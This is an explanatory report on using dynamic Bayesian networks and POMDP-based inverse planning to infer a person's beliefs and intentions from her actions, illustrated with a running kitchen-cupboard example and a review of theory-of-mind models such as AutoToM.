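# Modelling intentional action with dynamic Bayesian networks

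## Intentional action, Bayesian networks and partial observation

People explain what others do by citing their mental states. Suppose that Ruth, a guest in a friend's kitchen, opens the left-hand cupboard to look for tea. It holds plates, and the tea is in the right-hand cupboard. Her host can explain the mistake by saying that Ruth wants tea, believes it is on the left, and intends to make a cup now. If any of the three were missing, her action would need another explanation. For example, if Ruth wanted tea but had decided to wait until after lunch, she would not open the cupboard.

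A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) turns an explanation of this kind into a probability model. It represents a person over time with five linked variables: the state of the world (S), what the person observes (O), believes (B) and intends (I), and what she does (A). Ruth is the agent, whom the network models, and her host is the observer, who uses the network to draw inferences about her. The host can calculate forward, from mental states to likely behaviour, or backward, from behaviour to the mental states that probably produced it.

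### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network without the time dimension is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Pearl, a computer scientist, reads the arrows as causal influences and the conditional probabilities as the strength of those influences. That reading suits beliefs and intentions because, in the everyday explanation of Ruth's act, they cause it rather than merely accompany it.

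Take a small version of the kitchen with four variables of two values each. S is where the tea is. B is what Ruth believes about that: either she gives the left cupboard a probability of 0.8, or she gives the right one 0.8. I is what she is set on getting, tea or a plate, and A is the cupboard she opens. Arrows run from S to B, from B to A and from I to A. With invented numbers, the host's table for the action could be this:

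| Ruth intends to get | She thinks the tea is probably | Chance she opens left | Chance she opens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | on the left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| tea | on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| a plate | on the left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a plate | on the right | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The probability of any complete story about the kitchen is the product of one entry from each table:

P(S, B, I, A) = P(S) · P(B | S) · P(I) · P(A | B, I)

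Without the arrows, the host would need fifteen independent numbers to cover every combination of four two-valued variables. With them, eight are enough.

The saving comes from omitting arrows, and each omission is a substantive claim. By leaving out an arrow from S to A, the host claims that once Ruth's belief and intention are settled, the true place of the tea makes no further difference to which cupboard she opens. The tea's location can affect her action only through her belief about it, which is why the model can accommodate mistakes. No arrow joins I and B either, so the host assumes that wanting tea does not make Ruth more confident about where it is. Including an arrow commits the host to less, because it allows for an influence without requiring one. For example, the last two rows of the table are identical because Ruth's belief about the tea has no effect when she wants a plate,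 even though there is an arrow from B to A.

The host can now infer what Ruth wants and believes from what she does. He knows that the tea is on the right. Suppose he thinks it 80% likely that Ruth wants tea, and 30% likely that a guest would wrongly expect to find it on the left. She opens the left cupboard. Multiplying the entries and rescaling them to sum to one gives a probability of about 0.48 that she wants tea and is wrong about where it is, 0.40 that she wants a plate, and 0.12 that she wants tea, knows roughly where it is, and slipped. Belief and intention were independent before she moved, but her action makes them dependent. If the host then learns that she did want tea, the probability that she had the wrong cupboard in mind rises from 0.60 to 0.79.

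### Adding time

A single act leaves the host with two plausible explanations. What Ruth does next would help the host choose between them. To use that evidence, the network has to represent more than one point in time.

*Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 2002) defines a DBN as a model of sequential data in which all arrows are directed, both within a time step and between steps. "Dynamic" means that the modelled system changes, while the graph stays the same. *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time* (Russell and Norvig, 2002) points out that extending a network over time makes the set of variables unbounded, so the modeller might have to write a separate table for every variable at every step. A variable could also have parents arbitrarily far in the past.

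Two assumptions remove these problems. The first is that the tables stay the same from one step to the next, so that a finite set of numbers covers a sequence of any length. The other is the Markov assumption, which in its first-order form allows a variable to have parents only in its own time step or in the one just before. A modeller then needs just two pieces, a network for the opening step and a two-slice network that shows how one step depends on the last. Writing Zₜ for all the variables at step t, the probability of a whole history is

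P(Z₁, …, Z_T) = P(Z₁) · P(Z₂ | Z₁) · P(Z₃ | Z₂) · … · P(Z_T | Z_{T−1})

and each factor is itself a product of table entries, one for each variable given its parents.

The Markov assumption requires anything from the past that still matters to be represented in some variable of the previous step. If Ruth ignores the left cupboard now because she looked into it a minute ago, her belief at the previous step must reflect what she saw.

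The Markov assumption implies a pattern of durations that few intentions follow. Murphy shows that if a value in a Markov chain persists at each step with a fixed probability p, it lasts exactly d steps with probability (1 − p)·p^(d−1). For an intention with p = 0.9, the average duration is ten steps, but the most likely duration is one. An intention to make tea, by contrast, tends to last until the tea is made. One of Murphy's remedies is to add a variable that counts down the steps remaining before the value may change. This restores the Markov assumption, but makes the network larger and calculation slower.

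### Acting on a partial view

The tables for belief and action need some account of how an agent who cannot see everything ought to think and choose. The standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the formulation of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, it has six parts:

- a set of states of the world
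- a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward for each action in each state
- a set of possible observations
- observation probabilities P(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o after action a has led to s′

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. She never sees the state itself, so Kaelbling and colleagues divide her into two components, one that updates her belief about the state and a policy that chooses actions based on that belief.

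A belief b is a probability distribution over states. It would not do for the agent to keep only her best guess, because how unsure she is bears on whether she should stop and find out more. After she takes action a and observes o, the new probability of each state s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the effects of the action. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers that of the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose Ruth assigns a probability of 0.8 to the tea being in the left cupboard, opens it and sees no tea, and that she would overlook tea in front of her one time in ten. Opening the cupboard does not move the tea, so the sum leaves her belief unchanged. Her new probability for the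 left cupboard is 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.29.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which the sum does matter. A robot is in a row of four cells and can recognise only the third, its goal. At first it considers the other three equally likely. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. After one attempt to move east, if it does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After a second attempt with the same observation, its belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern wall, even though its two observations were identical.

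A belief computed in this way is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, meaning that an agent who has the belief could learn nothing more about the present state from further details of her past actions and observations. This makes the Markov assumption tolerable for an ideal agent, who can forget those details as long as she keeps the distribution. It holds only if she uses the right probabilities and calculates without error. The framework also does not distinguish between acting to change things and acting to find things out. Opening a cupboard gives Ruth access to what is inside and shows her what is there, and a good policy takes both effects into account.

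### Choosing well, but not always

An ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. Real agents do not, and a host who assumed that Ruth did would have no way to explain a slip. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, instead use a softmax policy, in which better actions are more probable but none is certain. With belief and intention as its inputs, it reads

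P(a | b, i) = exp(β · Q(b, i, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · Q(b, i, a′))

Q is the expected value, minus the cost, of taking action a now for an agent with belief b and intention i. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach those of the ideal agent.

Some of the figures in the table for the kitchen example can now be derived. Suppose that opening the cupboard that holds the tea is worth 1, opening the other is worth 0, and only the next move counts. If Ruth believes with probability 0.8 that the tea is in the left-hand cupboard, the two options are worth 0.8 and 0.2. A β of about 3.7 then gives the 0.9 probability in the first row that she opens the left-hand cupboard, whereas a β of 1 would give 0.65. Once she has looked in the left-hand cupboard and her belief has shifted, the same β gives a probability of 0.83 that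 she turns to the right-hand one.

### Desire, goal and intention

People ordinarily distinguish wanting tea from intending to get it, though this report has so far treated the two as nearly interchangeable. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, begin with Brian, who talks to his friends about marrying Lisa, writes about it in his diary and glows when the subject comes up. Lisa still cannot tell how serious he is, because she has ample evidence that he wants to marry her but none that he has decided to propose. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Bertram F. Malle and Joshua Knobe's The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, summarises their theory as the claim that people take desires to lead to intentions on the way to action.

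A desire is something the agent wants, whether or not she is set on pursuing it, and her desires can conflict. A goal is an outcome she acts to bring about. An intention is what she is currently set on doing or achieving, which may be a goal or a particular way of reaching one. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intention as a commitment that guides later reasoning. Models of how people infer others' mental states often have no separate variable for intention. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) represent the agent's desires with a reward function, which they hold fixed while the agent moves. Adding a variable I that can change from step to step is a further modelling decision, and it gives the observer one more thing to be uncertain about.

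### Whose uncertainty?

Ruth's uncertainty and her host's are both probability distributions, and they are easy to confuse. Ruth's distribution is over the places in the kitchen where the tea might be. Her host's is over Ruth's possible beliefs and intentions, so he may know exactly where the tea is and have little idea where she thinks it is. Each belief he considers is itself a distribution over places, which he treats as one value of the variable B.

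The two distributions also change on different evidence. Ruth updates hers when she sees the plates, and the host updates his when she leaves the plates alone and turns to the other cupboard. If her intention has not changed between the two moves, the probability that she wants a plate falls from 0.40 to about 0.07, and the probability that she was mistakenly looking for tea there rises to 0.71. To calculate these figures, the host has to include Ruth's own updating by working out how seeing the plates would have changed each belief she may have started with.

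The observer does not have to know the state either. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office for lunch, passes a Korean food truck and walks round a building to a parking spot that he could not see before. An observer who cannot see the spot, but sees that the student does not come back, can infer that a truck is parked there and that he prefers it to the Korean one. In the model, the situation may be partly hidden from the agent, the observer or both. The agent does not reason about being watched.

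Even β partly describes the observer. In the food-truck work, Baker and colleagues fitted it to the judgements of the people who watched the student, so its value reflects how erratic those people expected him to be rather than how erratic hungry students actually are.

### Where the approach came from

One source is plan recognition, the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to infer someone's plans from a few observed actions. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses rules to build a Bayesian network from a store of facts about the world, then searches the network for the most probable plans. Cognitive scientists have studied how people make these inferences. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker and colleagues object that probabilistic plan recognition typically stored plans as fixed pairings of situations and actions, which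 fail when the surroundings change unexpectedly. For example, if the host moves the tea and tells Ruth, a record of which cupboard she used to open doesn't help predict what she will do, but a model in which she plans afresh from her beliefs still works.

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe put a planning agent inside the observer's network and inferred her goal from her actions, a method they called inverse planning. The first version assumed that the agent knew her surroundings. The 2011 model used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) instead, so that she could be wrong about them. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) have since extended the method to language in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, where joint inference about an agent's goals, beliefs and plans supplies the meaning of sentences about what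 she thinks.

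## Choosing the variables and the arrows between them

Suppose the host has rearranged his kitchen, and one cupboard now holds coffee and the other tea. Ruth knows this but is unsure which cupboard holds which. To model her over time, the host has to decide what each of the five variables contains and which variables influence which others.

### Building the network arrow by arrow

What Ruth sees depends on where the coffee is and which cupboard is open, so the state S must include both, and an arrow runs from S to O. What she sees changes what she believes, so another arrow runs from O to B. Her belief also depends on her previous belief and her previous action, so an arrow runs from each of these to B. For example, if she sees a tin of tea, she needs to know which door she opened to conclude anything about the left-hand cupboard.

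If Ruth starts to think that the coffee has run out, she may settle for tea, so an arrow runs from B to I. Another runs from the previous intention to the present one, because people usually go on intending what they intended a moment ago. Belief and intention together determine how likely each action is. Arrows also run from the action and the present state to the next state. If Ruth opens the left-hand cupboard, the next state has that cupboard open and the coffee where it was.

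Multiplying the tables over T steps gives the probability of a complete history:

P(s, o, b, i, a) = P(s₁) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | sₜ) · P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) · P(iₜ | iₜ₋₁, bₜ) · P(aₜ | bₜ, iₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The last factor drops out at step T, where the history ends. At the first step there is no earlier belief, action or intention, so the host supplies the priors P(b₁ | o₁) and P(i₁ | b₁) instead.

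If Ruth updates by Bayes' rule, her old belief, her last action and her new observation determine her new belief, so the table for later beliefs contains only zeros and ones. Baker and colleagues treat belief this way in their food-truck model. Their observer is uncertain about the student's later beliefs because he does not know the belief the student started with. A belief can take infinitely many values, so Baker and colleagues restrict it to a coarse grid. They do the same with the rewards, allowing seven values for each of three trucks, which gives 343 possible sets of desires.

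### The cupboard example in numbers

For the new kitchen, the host can fill in most of the tables in words:

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| First state | Both cupboards are shut. The coffee is on the left or on the right, with probability 0.5 each. |
| Observation | With both cupboards shut, Ruth sees two doors, whatever is behind them. With one open, she sees correctly what it holds. |
| First belief | Ruth thinks the coffee is on the left with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1. The host gives each of these beliefs 0.5, wherever the coffee really is. |
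| Later belief | Once she has looked into either cupboard, her probability that the coffee is on the left is 1 or 0. |
| First intention | Coffee or tea, 0.5 each, whatever she believes. |
| Later intention | The same as before. |
| Next state | The cupboard she has just opened is open and the other is shut. The coffee stays where it is. |

The action table comes from the softmax policy, with β = 3. The value of opening a cupboard is the probability, in Ruth's eyes, of finding the drink she intends to get. These are the figures for her first move:

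| Ruth intends to get | Her probability that coffee is on the left | Value of left | Value of right | Chance she opens left | Chance she opens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| coffee | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| tea | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| tea | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Once she has looked into a cupboard, the values are 1 and 0, and she opens the one with her drink with probability 0.95. The example ends when she finds it.

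In one complete story, the coffee is on the right, Ruth thinks it is probably on the left, and she intends to get some. She opens the left-hand cupboard, sees tea and turns to the right-hand one. The probability of this story is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.11. Every other factor equals one, because what Ruth sees, how she updates her beliefs and what happens to the doors are all deterministic in this example.

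### What each missing arrow rules out

As in the smaller kitchen network, no arrow runs from S to A, so the world affects action only through belief. Modellers can break this rule by accident. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, describe Zoe, who wants to meet Ali in a bar but does not know which bar he has chosen. A programmer might treat the two choices as random variables and give extra weight to outcomes in which they match. The program then predicts that they will almost certainly meet, as if Zoe knew Ali's choice, because the weighting acts on his choice as well as hers. The programmer should have weighted only her choice, by her expected chance of meeting him. The compiler for memo, the programming language Chandra and colleagues use, rejects the faulty version.

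An arrow from S to A is harmless if it carries only facts that the agent is sure to know. For example, Baker and colleagues use a policy that takes the student's position as an input alongside his belief, and the student always knows where he is standing.

There is also no arrow from S to B or I. If the host moves the coffee while Ruth is out of the room, her belief and intention stay the same until she notices. If he tells her, he has to count his remark as one of her observations.

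There is no arrow from I to O, so in this model Ruth notices things equally well whatever she is after, which is not true of everyone. Modelling wishful thinking would require an arrow from I to B, which this network, like the smaller one, omits. Her intention can still affect what she learns, because it influences which cupboard she opens.

No arrow runs from one action to the next either. Ruth's movements form a sequence only because her beliefs and intentions persist, so the model cannot represent her opening the left-hand cupboard out of habit. There is also no arrow from A to the next I, so doing something does not in itself end the intention to do it. Ruth stops looking for coffee because she believes she has found it. This assumption is plausible, since a cook who forgets that she has salted the soup may well salt it again.

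The host can also omit the arrow from the last action to the observation, which Kaelbling and colleagues include, because the state already includes which cupboard is open. If Ruth shook a tin to hear what was inside, the host would have to add the sound to the state or restore the arrow.

Two simplified versions of the food-truck model, both from Baker and colleagues, show what the belief arrows contribute. In one, the student knows where every truck is, so his belief always matches the truth. In the other, he starts with a belief and never updates it, which amounts to deleting the arrow from O to B. Both versions fitted people's judgements worse than the full model.

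### Fixed goals, changing intentions and desires

If the host watches Ruth for a single trip to the cupboards, he can treat her intention as fixed, so that every action adds evidence about the same unknown. Over a whole morning she will finish one thing and start another, and with a fixed intention, the model would have to represent the change as a series of mistakes. In their work on goal inference, Baker and colleagues compared models with fixed goals, changing goals and goals reached through a subgoal. The model with changing goals best matched people's judgements in two experiments. The model with subgoals did best in a third, where people saw several routes from different starting points that fitted the same intermediate stop. The best way to model intention therefore depends on what the observer sees.

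Whether a variable's value has to change over time also depends on what the variable stands for. Suppose a student walks past the Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. If the network has only a variable for his current target, its value has to change when he turns round. If the network instead has a fixed reward for each truck, his preferences can stay the same. On this account, he prefers the Mexican truck to both, learns that it is not there, and takes his second choice.

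Fixed rewards can thus explain why the student changes direction without assuming that he changed his mind. But Baker and colleagues say that they did not try to separate his general desires from his goals or intentions at particular moments. To someone watching, he first seems to have the goal of finding out what is behind the building and then the goal of going back. The model produces the right movements without representing either goal, which would be a drawback for an observer who wanted to know what the student had decided to do next.

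A modeller can add a variable for desire, with an arrow from it to intention. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses this kind of structure, making the agent's goal depend on her rewards and costs. The method lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief, and initially weights each by the probability of the goal given the other three. The number of combinations grows quickly; five candidates for each of the four would make 625. The goal's probability also depends on the actual starting state, but if the agent may be mistaken about that state, it would make more sense to use her belief about it instead.

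### A target, a plan or a policy

In the cupboard example, the values of I are targets, and the softmax policy determines how Ruth pursues them. This choice of values suits short tasks in surroundings that may change. In a long task, an observer may know the target from the start and want to know which step comes next.

Krauthausen and Hanebeck, in *Intention Recognition for Partial-Order Plans Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, treat an intention as a plan with several layers. Their example is a person assembling a shelf. The intention to assemble the main board leads to the intention to insert a dowel, which leads to grasping one. The dowels have to go in before the boards, but other steps can come in any order. The network has to track which steps are complete, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Krauthausen and Hanebeck reduce this number by separating parts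 of the plan that do not depend on each other. If one part has to be finished before another begins, and each has ten possible states, the network needs to handle about twenty states instead of a hundred.

The value of I can also be a policy, which specifies how the agent responds to each situation instead of listing steps. Krauthausen and Hanebeck build on an earlier model of this kind, in which higher-level policies select lower-level ones. A policy suits an agent who keeps reacting to events, but a plan makes it easier to work out how much of a task remains.

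Some observers need less detail. Han and Pereira (2010), in *Anytime Intention Recognition via Incremental Bayesian Network Reconstruction*, keep intentions abstract. When someone takes a car out of a garage, their network first represents only whether she intends to travel, not whether she is going to the beach or the mountains. They cite Bratman's observation that people typically settle on partial plans and fill in the details later.

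People can also have several intentions at once. Ruth might intend both to make coffee and to lay the table, which a variable with the values coffee and tea cannot represent. Han and Pereira, in *Context-dependent Incremental Intention Recognition through Bayesian Network Model Construction*, give each intention its own true-or-false variable and combine their effects with a rule called noisy-OR. If intention k would lead to an action with probability qₖ on its own, the probability of the action is

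1 − ∏ₖ (1 − qₖ)

where the product covers the intentions the agent currently has. If coffee alone would lead Ruth to open the left-hand cupboard with probability 0.9, and laying the table would do so with probability 0.5, the two together give 0.95. Under this rule, an extra intention can never make an action less likely. It therefore cannot represent a guest who intends to make coffee and also to let everyone sleep, and who leaves the grinder alone for that reason. When two intentions exclude each other, Han and Pereira merge them into one variable with a value for each.

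### What the observer sees

The arrows describe how Ruth works, so the same network can serve observers with different data. Her host sees her actions and perhaps the contents of the cupboards, and he can work out what she sees from where she is standing. In the food-truck model, the observer sees the student's movements and the layout of the campus, but the student's beliefs and desires are hidden.

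A robot may have to infer a person's actions as well as their intention. Schrempf and Hanebeck (2005), in *A Generic Model for Estimating User Intentions in Human-Robot Cooperation*, consider a household robot that has to tell whether someone wants to fill the dishwasher or lay the table. It relies on cameras, a laser scanner and an audio system, any of which can give wrong readings. They therefore add a layer of measurements below actions such as opening the cupboard, opening the dishwasher and taking a plate. They call the network hybrid because it combines discrete variables, such as which task the person intends, with continuous ones, such as distances. The measurements are the observer's data, distinct from O, which is what the agent herself perceives.

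An observer can also miss an action and see only its result. Han and Pereira handle this case by placing the effects of actions at the bottom of their network. The next state has the same role in the five-variable network, since an open cupboard is evidence that someone opened it.

### Networks with and without beliefs

Several of these designs have no belief variable. Han and Pereira's network extends Heinze's three-level model, in which intentions lead to activities and activities change the state of the world. Recognising an intention means working back through these levels. Han and Pereira add a layer above the intentions for causes such as a person's habits or the time of day. When the situation changes, they recalculate the probabilities of the causes and keep the tables for intentions and actions unchanged.

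| Layout | What influences the intention | Separate belief variable | What connects one time step to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Pereira | causes, such as habits or the time of day | no | no arrows; the network grows as the observer sees new actions |
| Schrempf and Hanebeck | the previous intention and domain knowledge, such as which room the person is in | no | intention to intention, action to action |
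| Krauthausen and Hanebeck | the previous intention, the intention one layer up and the state of the task | no | intentions and task state at each layer |
| Baker and colleagues | no separate intention; fixed rewards represent desire | yes | belief to belief, and the agent's movement |
| Five-variable network | the previous intention and the present belief | yes | state, belief and intention to their next values; action to the next state and belief |

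A network that leaves out belief is smaller and can still be useful. Han and Pereira tested a very simple one on records of 56 people carrying out set tasks in the Linux operating system, covering 19 goals and 43 kinds of command. Their network has one intention variable, with an arrow from it to each command, and ignores the order of the commands. When a single goal was probable enough for the network to predict it, the prediction was right 78.6% of the time, but these correct predictions covered only 30.8% of the opportunities to predict. When the network could give four candidate goals, the figures rose to 88.3% and 61.2%.

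Some of the users typed wrong commands because they knew too little about Linux. The network can learn that people with a certain goal often type a certain wrong command, which is enough to guess the goal. It cannot represent what they had misunderstood, so it would be of little help to a program meant to correct them. The household robot would face the same problem if someone opened the dishwasher in the mistaken belief that the clean plates were in it. A network without a belief variable would treat her action as evidence that she wants to fill it.

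Children may also move from assuming that people act on the facts to assuming that they act on their beliefs. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Goodman and colleagues in which a learner starts with a four-variable network, where agents act on the true state of the world. After watching an agent's behaviour, the learner moves to a five-variable network, which adds a variable for the agent's belief, based on what the agent perceives.

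### Choosing the network automatically

A person who understood the situation designed each of these networks by hand. Chandra and colleagues point out that a single Bayesian network has a fixed number of variables and arrows, while people reason about situations with any number of agents. One remedy is to generate a suitable network for each case from a set of rules, for example that beliefs and desires influence actions. Such rules do not help when the agent herself makes inferences about someone else's mind. If Zoe infers where Ali's office is from the bar where she met him, and uses that to choose a bar the next day, the model has to contain one inference inside another. Chandra and colleagues argue that this calls for a programming language instead of a network.

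Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the choice of variables and time steps with the help of a large language model. Given a story and a question about someone's mental state, their program first uses the language model to extract the states, actions and utterances. It then builds the smallest network that might answer the question, using only the last time step. The language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates the entries of the tables, after which the program calculates the answer by Bayes' rule. It scores the network M on the question q by

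U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α·|M|

X stands for the extracted facts, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer still is. |M| is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the penalty for each. If the score is too low, the program tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or an "interactive state", which includes another agent's beliefs and goals. It keeps the addition that improves the score most. If no addition helps enough, it includes the previous time step and tries again.

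One example concerns Kavya, a florist who sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The model must infer whether she believes they are fresh. The first network contains only the state, her observation and her belief. This isn't enough to determine whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733. The program then adds her action and her goal. She wants to make a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which is good evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

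In the February 2025 version, AutoToM answered 80.93% of questions correctly on average across five sets of test questions. GPT-4o, the OpenAI language model that it used internally, scored 63.39% on its own. When Zhang and colleagues specified the networks by hand instead of letting AutoToM choose them, the average was 82.68%, less than two percentage points higher. AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o was large on MMToM-QA, a test with long descriptions of people's movements (75.50% against 44.00%), and small on the short stories of BigToM (86.92% against 82.42%). All the language models in the comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not show how much the method would add to newer ones.

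Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of the procedure separately. A fixed POMDP layout did well on questions that suited it but poorly on others, and it needed much more computation. Using only the last time step lowered accuracy considerably, and using every time step also lowered it, which they attribute to distracting information. If the tables were correct, extra evidence should not make answers worse on average, so the language model's estimates probably contain errors that accumulate over a long sequence.

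One weakness of the scoring rule is that it rewards a network for confident answers, whether or not they are right. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes fails to identify a mental variable as relevant and selects an inadequate network. Its choices are also limited because the possible variables and most of the arrows come from existing models of decision-making. None of the variables it can add distinguishes what someone wants from what she has decided to do.

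Other systems from 2025 keep the layout fixed and automate the tables or the list of hypotheses. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the POMDP and uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is for a given goal and belief. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose what an agent might prefer and to estimate how likely each of her moves would be under each proposal. It tests this on ten routes past restaurants that may be open or closed and compares the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers gave every system the same list of candidate preferences to make the comparison possible, so the test does not show whether a language model would have proposed the right ones.

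## Modelling partial and biased beliefs

In the coffee example, the host considered only two possible beliefs for Ruth, out of the infinitely many probability distributions that could be values of B. Any list of candidate beliefs has to be finite, and the host can never infer a belief he left out.

### Counting possible beliefs

One way to make the list is to divide Ruth's confidence into k equal units, called particles, and to spread them over the n possible states in every possible way. The number of ways is

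C(n + k − 1, k) = (n + k − 1)! / (k! · (n − 1)!)

Suppose the coffee may be in any of three cupboards, and each particle is worth a probability of a third. Ruth can put all three particles on one cupboard (three ways), two on one and one on another (six ways), or one on each (one way). That makes ten possible beliefs, which matches C(5, 3). With particles worth a tenth, there are 66 possible beliefs about three cupboards and 92,378 about ten. If coffee, tea and sugar can each be in any of ten cupboards, there are 1,000 states, and even particles worth a third give about 167 million possible beliefs.

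*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses three particles to model how people judge statements about someone else's beliefs. Participants watched a character search boxes for the keys it needed to reach one of four gems, and rated sentences about what it believed. The model considered between 120 and 5,940 combinations of goal, starting state and starting belief. The lower total matches four goals, three states and ten beliefs, and the higher total matches four goals, nine states and 165 beliefs. The calculation took from 0.1 to about 20 seconds per action. The number of combinations did not grow as the character moved, because exact updating fixes every later belief once the starting belief is given.

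The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. The correlation fell to 0.10 when Ying and colleagues used a version in which the character always knew where the keys were, so for this task a rough belief variable was far better than none. Three particles are still too coarse to separate degrees of confidence that people distinguish. A character with three particles can never hold a probability between two-thirds and one, and the thresholds that best fitted people's ratings all fall in that range (0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "certain"). The model therefore counts a character as finding something likely only when the character is certain of it.

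*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* limits the growth in possible beliefs by keeping a separate distribution for the location of each object. In the kitchen with ten cupboards, particles that each carry a third of the probability would then give 220 possible beliefs about the coffee, 220 about the tea and 220 about the sugar. However, separate distributions cannot represent connections between objects. Ruth knows that one cupboard holds coffee and the other tea, so when she sees tea on the left, she concludes that the coffee is on the right. With separate distributions, she would learn nothing about the coffee from seeing the tea.

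### The agent's beliefs inside the modeller's network

In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, Milch and Koller (2000) calculate an agent's belief instead of listing the values it might take. The modeller and all the agents share one Bayesian network with one set of prior probabilities. Each agent has its own list of the variables it has observed by a given stage, and its belief is the shared distribution conditioned on those observations. Two agents who had observed the same things would therefore believe the same things.

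A statement about belief then becomes a new true-or-false variable. To represent the statement that Ruth thinks the coffee is at least 80% likely to be on the left, the algorithm finds which of her observations are relevant to the coffee's location and makes them the parents of the new variable. For each combination of their values, it uses the shared network to calculate the probability that the coffee is on the left, and sets the new variable to true if that probability is at least 0.8. The host can calculate the probability that the new variable is true, treat it as evidence, or use it in a further statement about what someone else thinks Ruth believes.

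Milch and Koller's example is an international crisis in which one government may have tested a vaccine meant to protect its rival's troops. They ask whether that government thinks it at least 80% likely that an attack would cause medium or high casualties. Of the five variables the government has observed by then, only two are relevant: whether the vaccine works and whether the government has developed a missile. It holds the belief in only one of the four combinations, when it has a missile and the vaccine does not work. The network gives a probability of 0.16 that the government holds this belief, which rises to 0.8 if the vaccine is assumed not to work.

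The modeller may also be unsure what an agent has seen. Milch and Koller represent this uncertainty with two more variables. One is for whether the agent observed the fact, and the other is for what she observed, with the value "unknown" if she did not observe it.

Under a shared prior, a guest can be wrong because of misleading evidence, but she cannot simply be overconfident. A modeller may not want this restriction. If Ruth's belief comes from the host's own network plus whatever she has seen, the host must expect her to be right on 90% of the occasions when she is 90% sure. His table for the coffee example breaks this rule by making her first belief independent of where the coffee is, so when she is 90% sure he expects her to be right half the time. Milch and Koller accept that representing every observation that has led people to disagree may be impractical. The alternative is to give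 each agent her own distribution, but they point out that the modeller must then decide what each agent thinks about the others' distributions, and so on without an obvious end.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) gives agents separate models. Each model is a block with its own variables and tables, and a further variable records which block an agent is using. For example, the coffee could be on the left in one block, on the right in another, and somewhere else in the host's own block. Gal and Pfeffer also distinguish the best strategy according to a block from what the agent actually does.

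Gal and Pfeffer tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors, with a program whose model allowed that its opponent might be following a simple prediction of the next move or anticipating the program's own play. It beat the ten leading entrants from an earlier competition, though they had limited those entrants to the last 100 rounds of play and stopped the strongest one from switching to random moves when it was losing.

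### Four departures from an ideal belief

The five-variable network also lets Ruth's probabilities differ from the host's. Her belief can fall short of the ideal in four ways, and each affects a particular table.

| Departure | In the kitchen | Table that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Both cupboards are shut, and nobody has told Ruth anything. | Observation: she sees the same thing whatever the state. |
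| False belief | She arrives sure that the coffee is on the left, and it is on the right. | First belief: the prior favours the wrong state. |
| Limited attention | She looks into the cupboard while talking and misses the tin. | Observation: some sightings come out blank. |
| Limited memory | She saw the tin a minute ago and has forgotten. | Later belief: the same evidence can lead to different beliefs, each with some probability. |
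| Biased updating | She sees the tin and draws too weak a conclusion from it. | Later belief: one belief still follows from the evidence, but the wrong one. |

Attention and memory count as one departure here, but they need separate rows because they act at different points.

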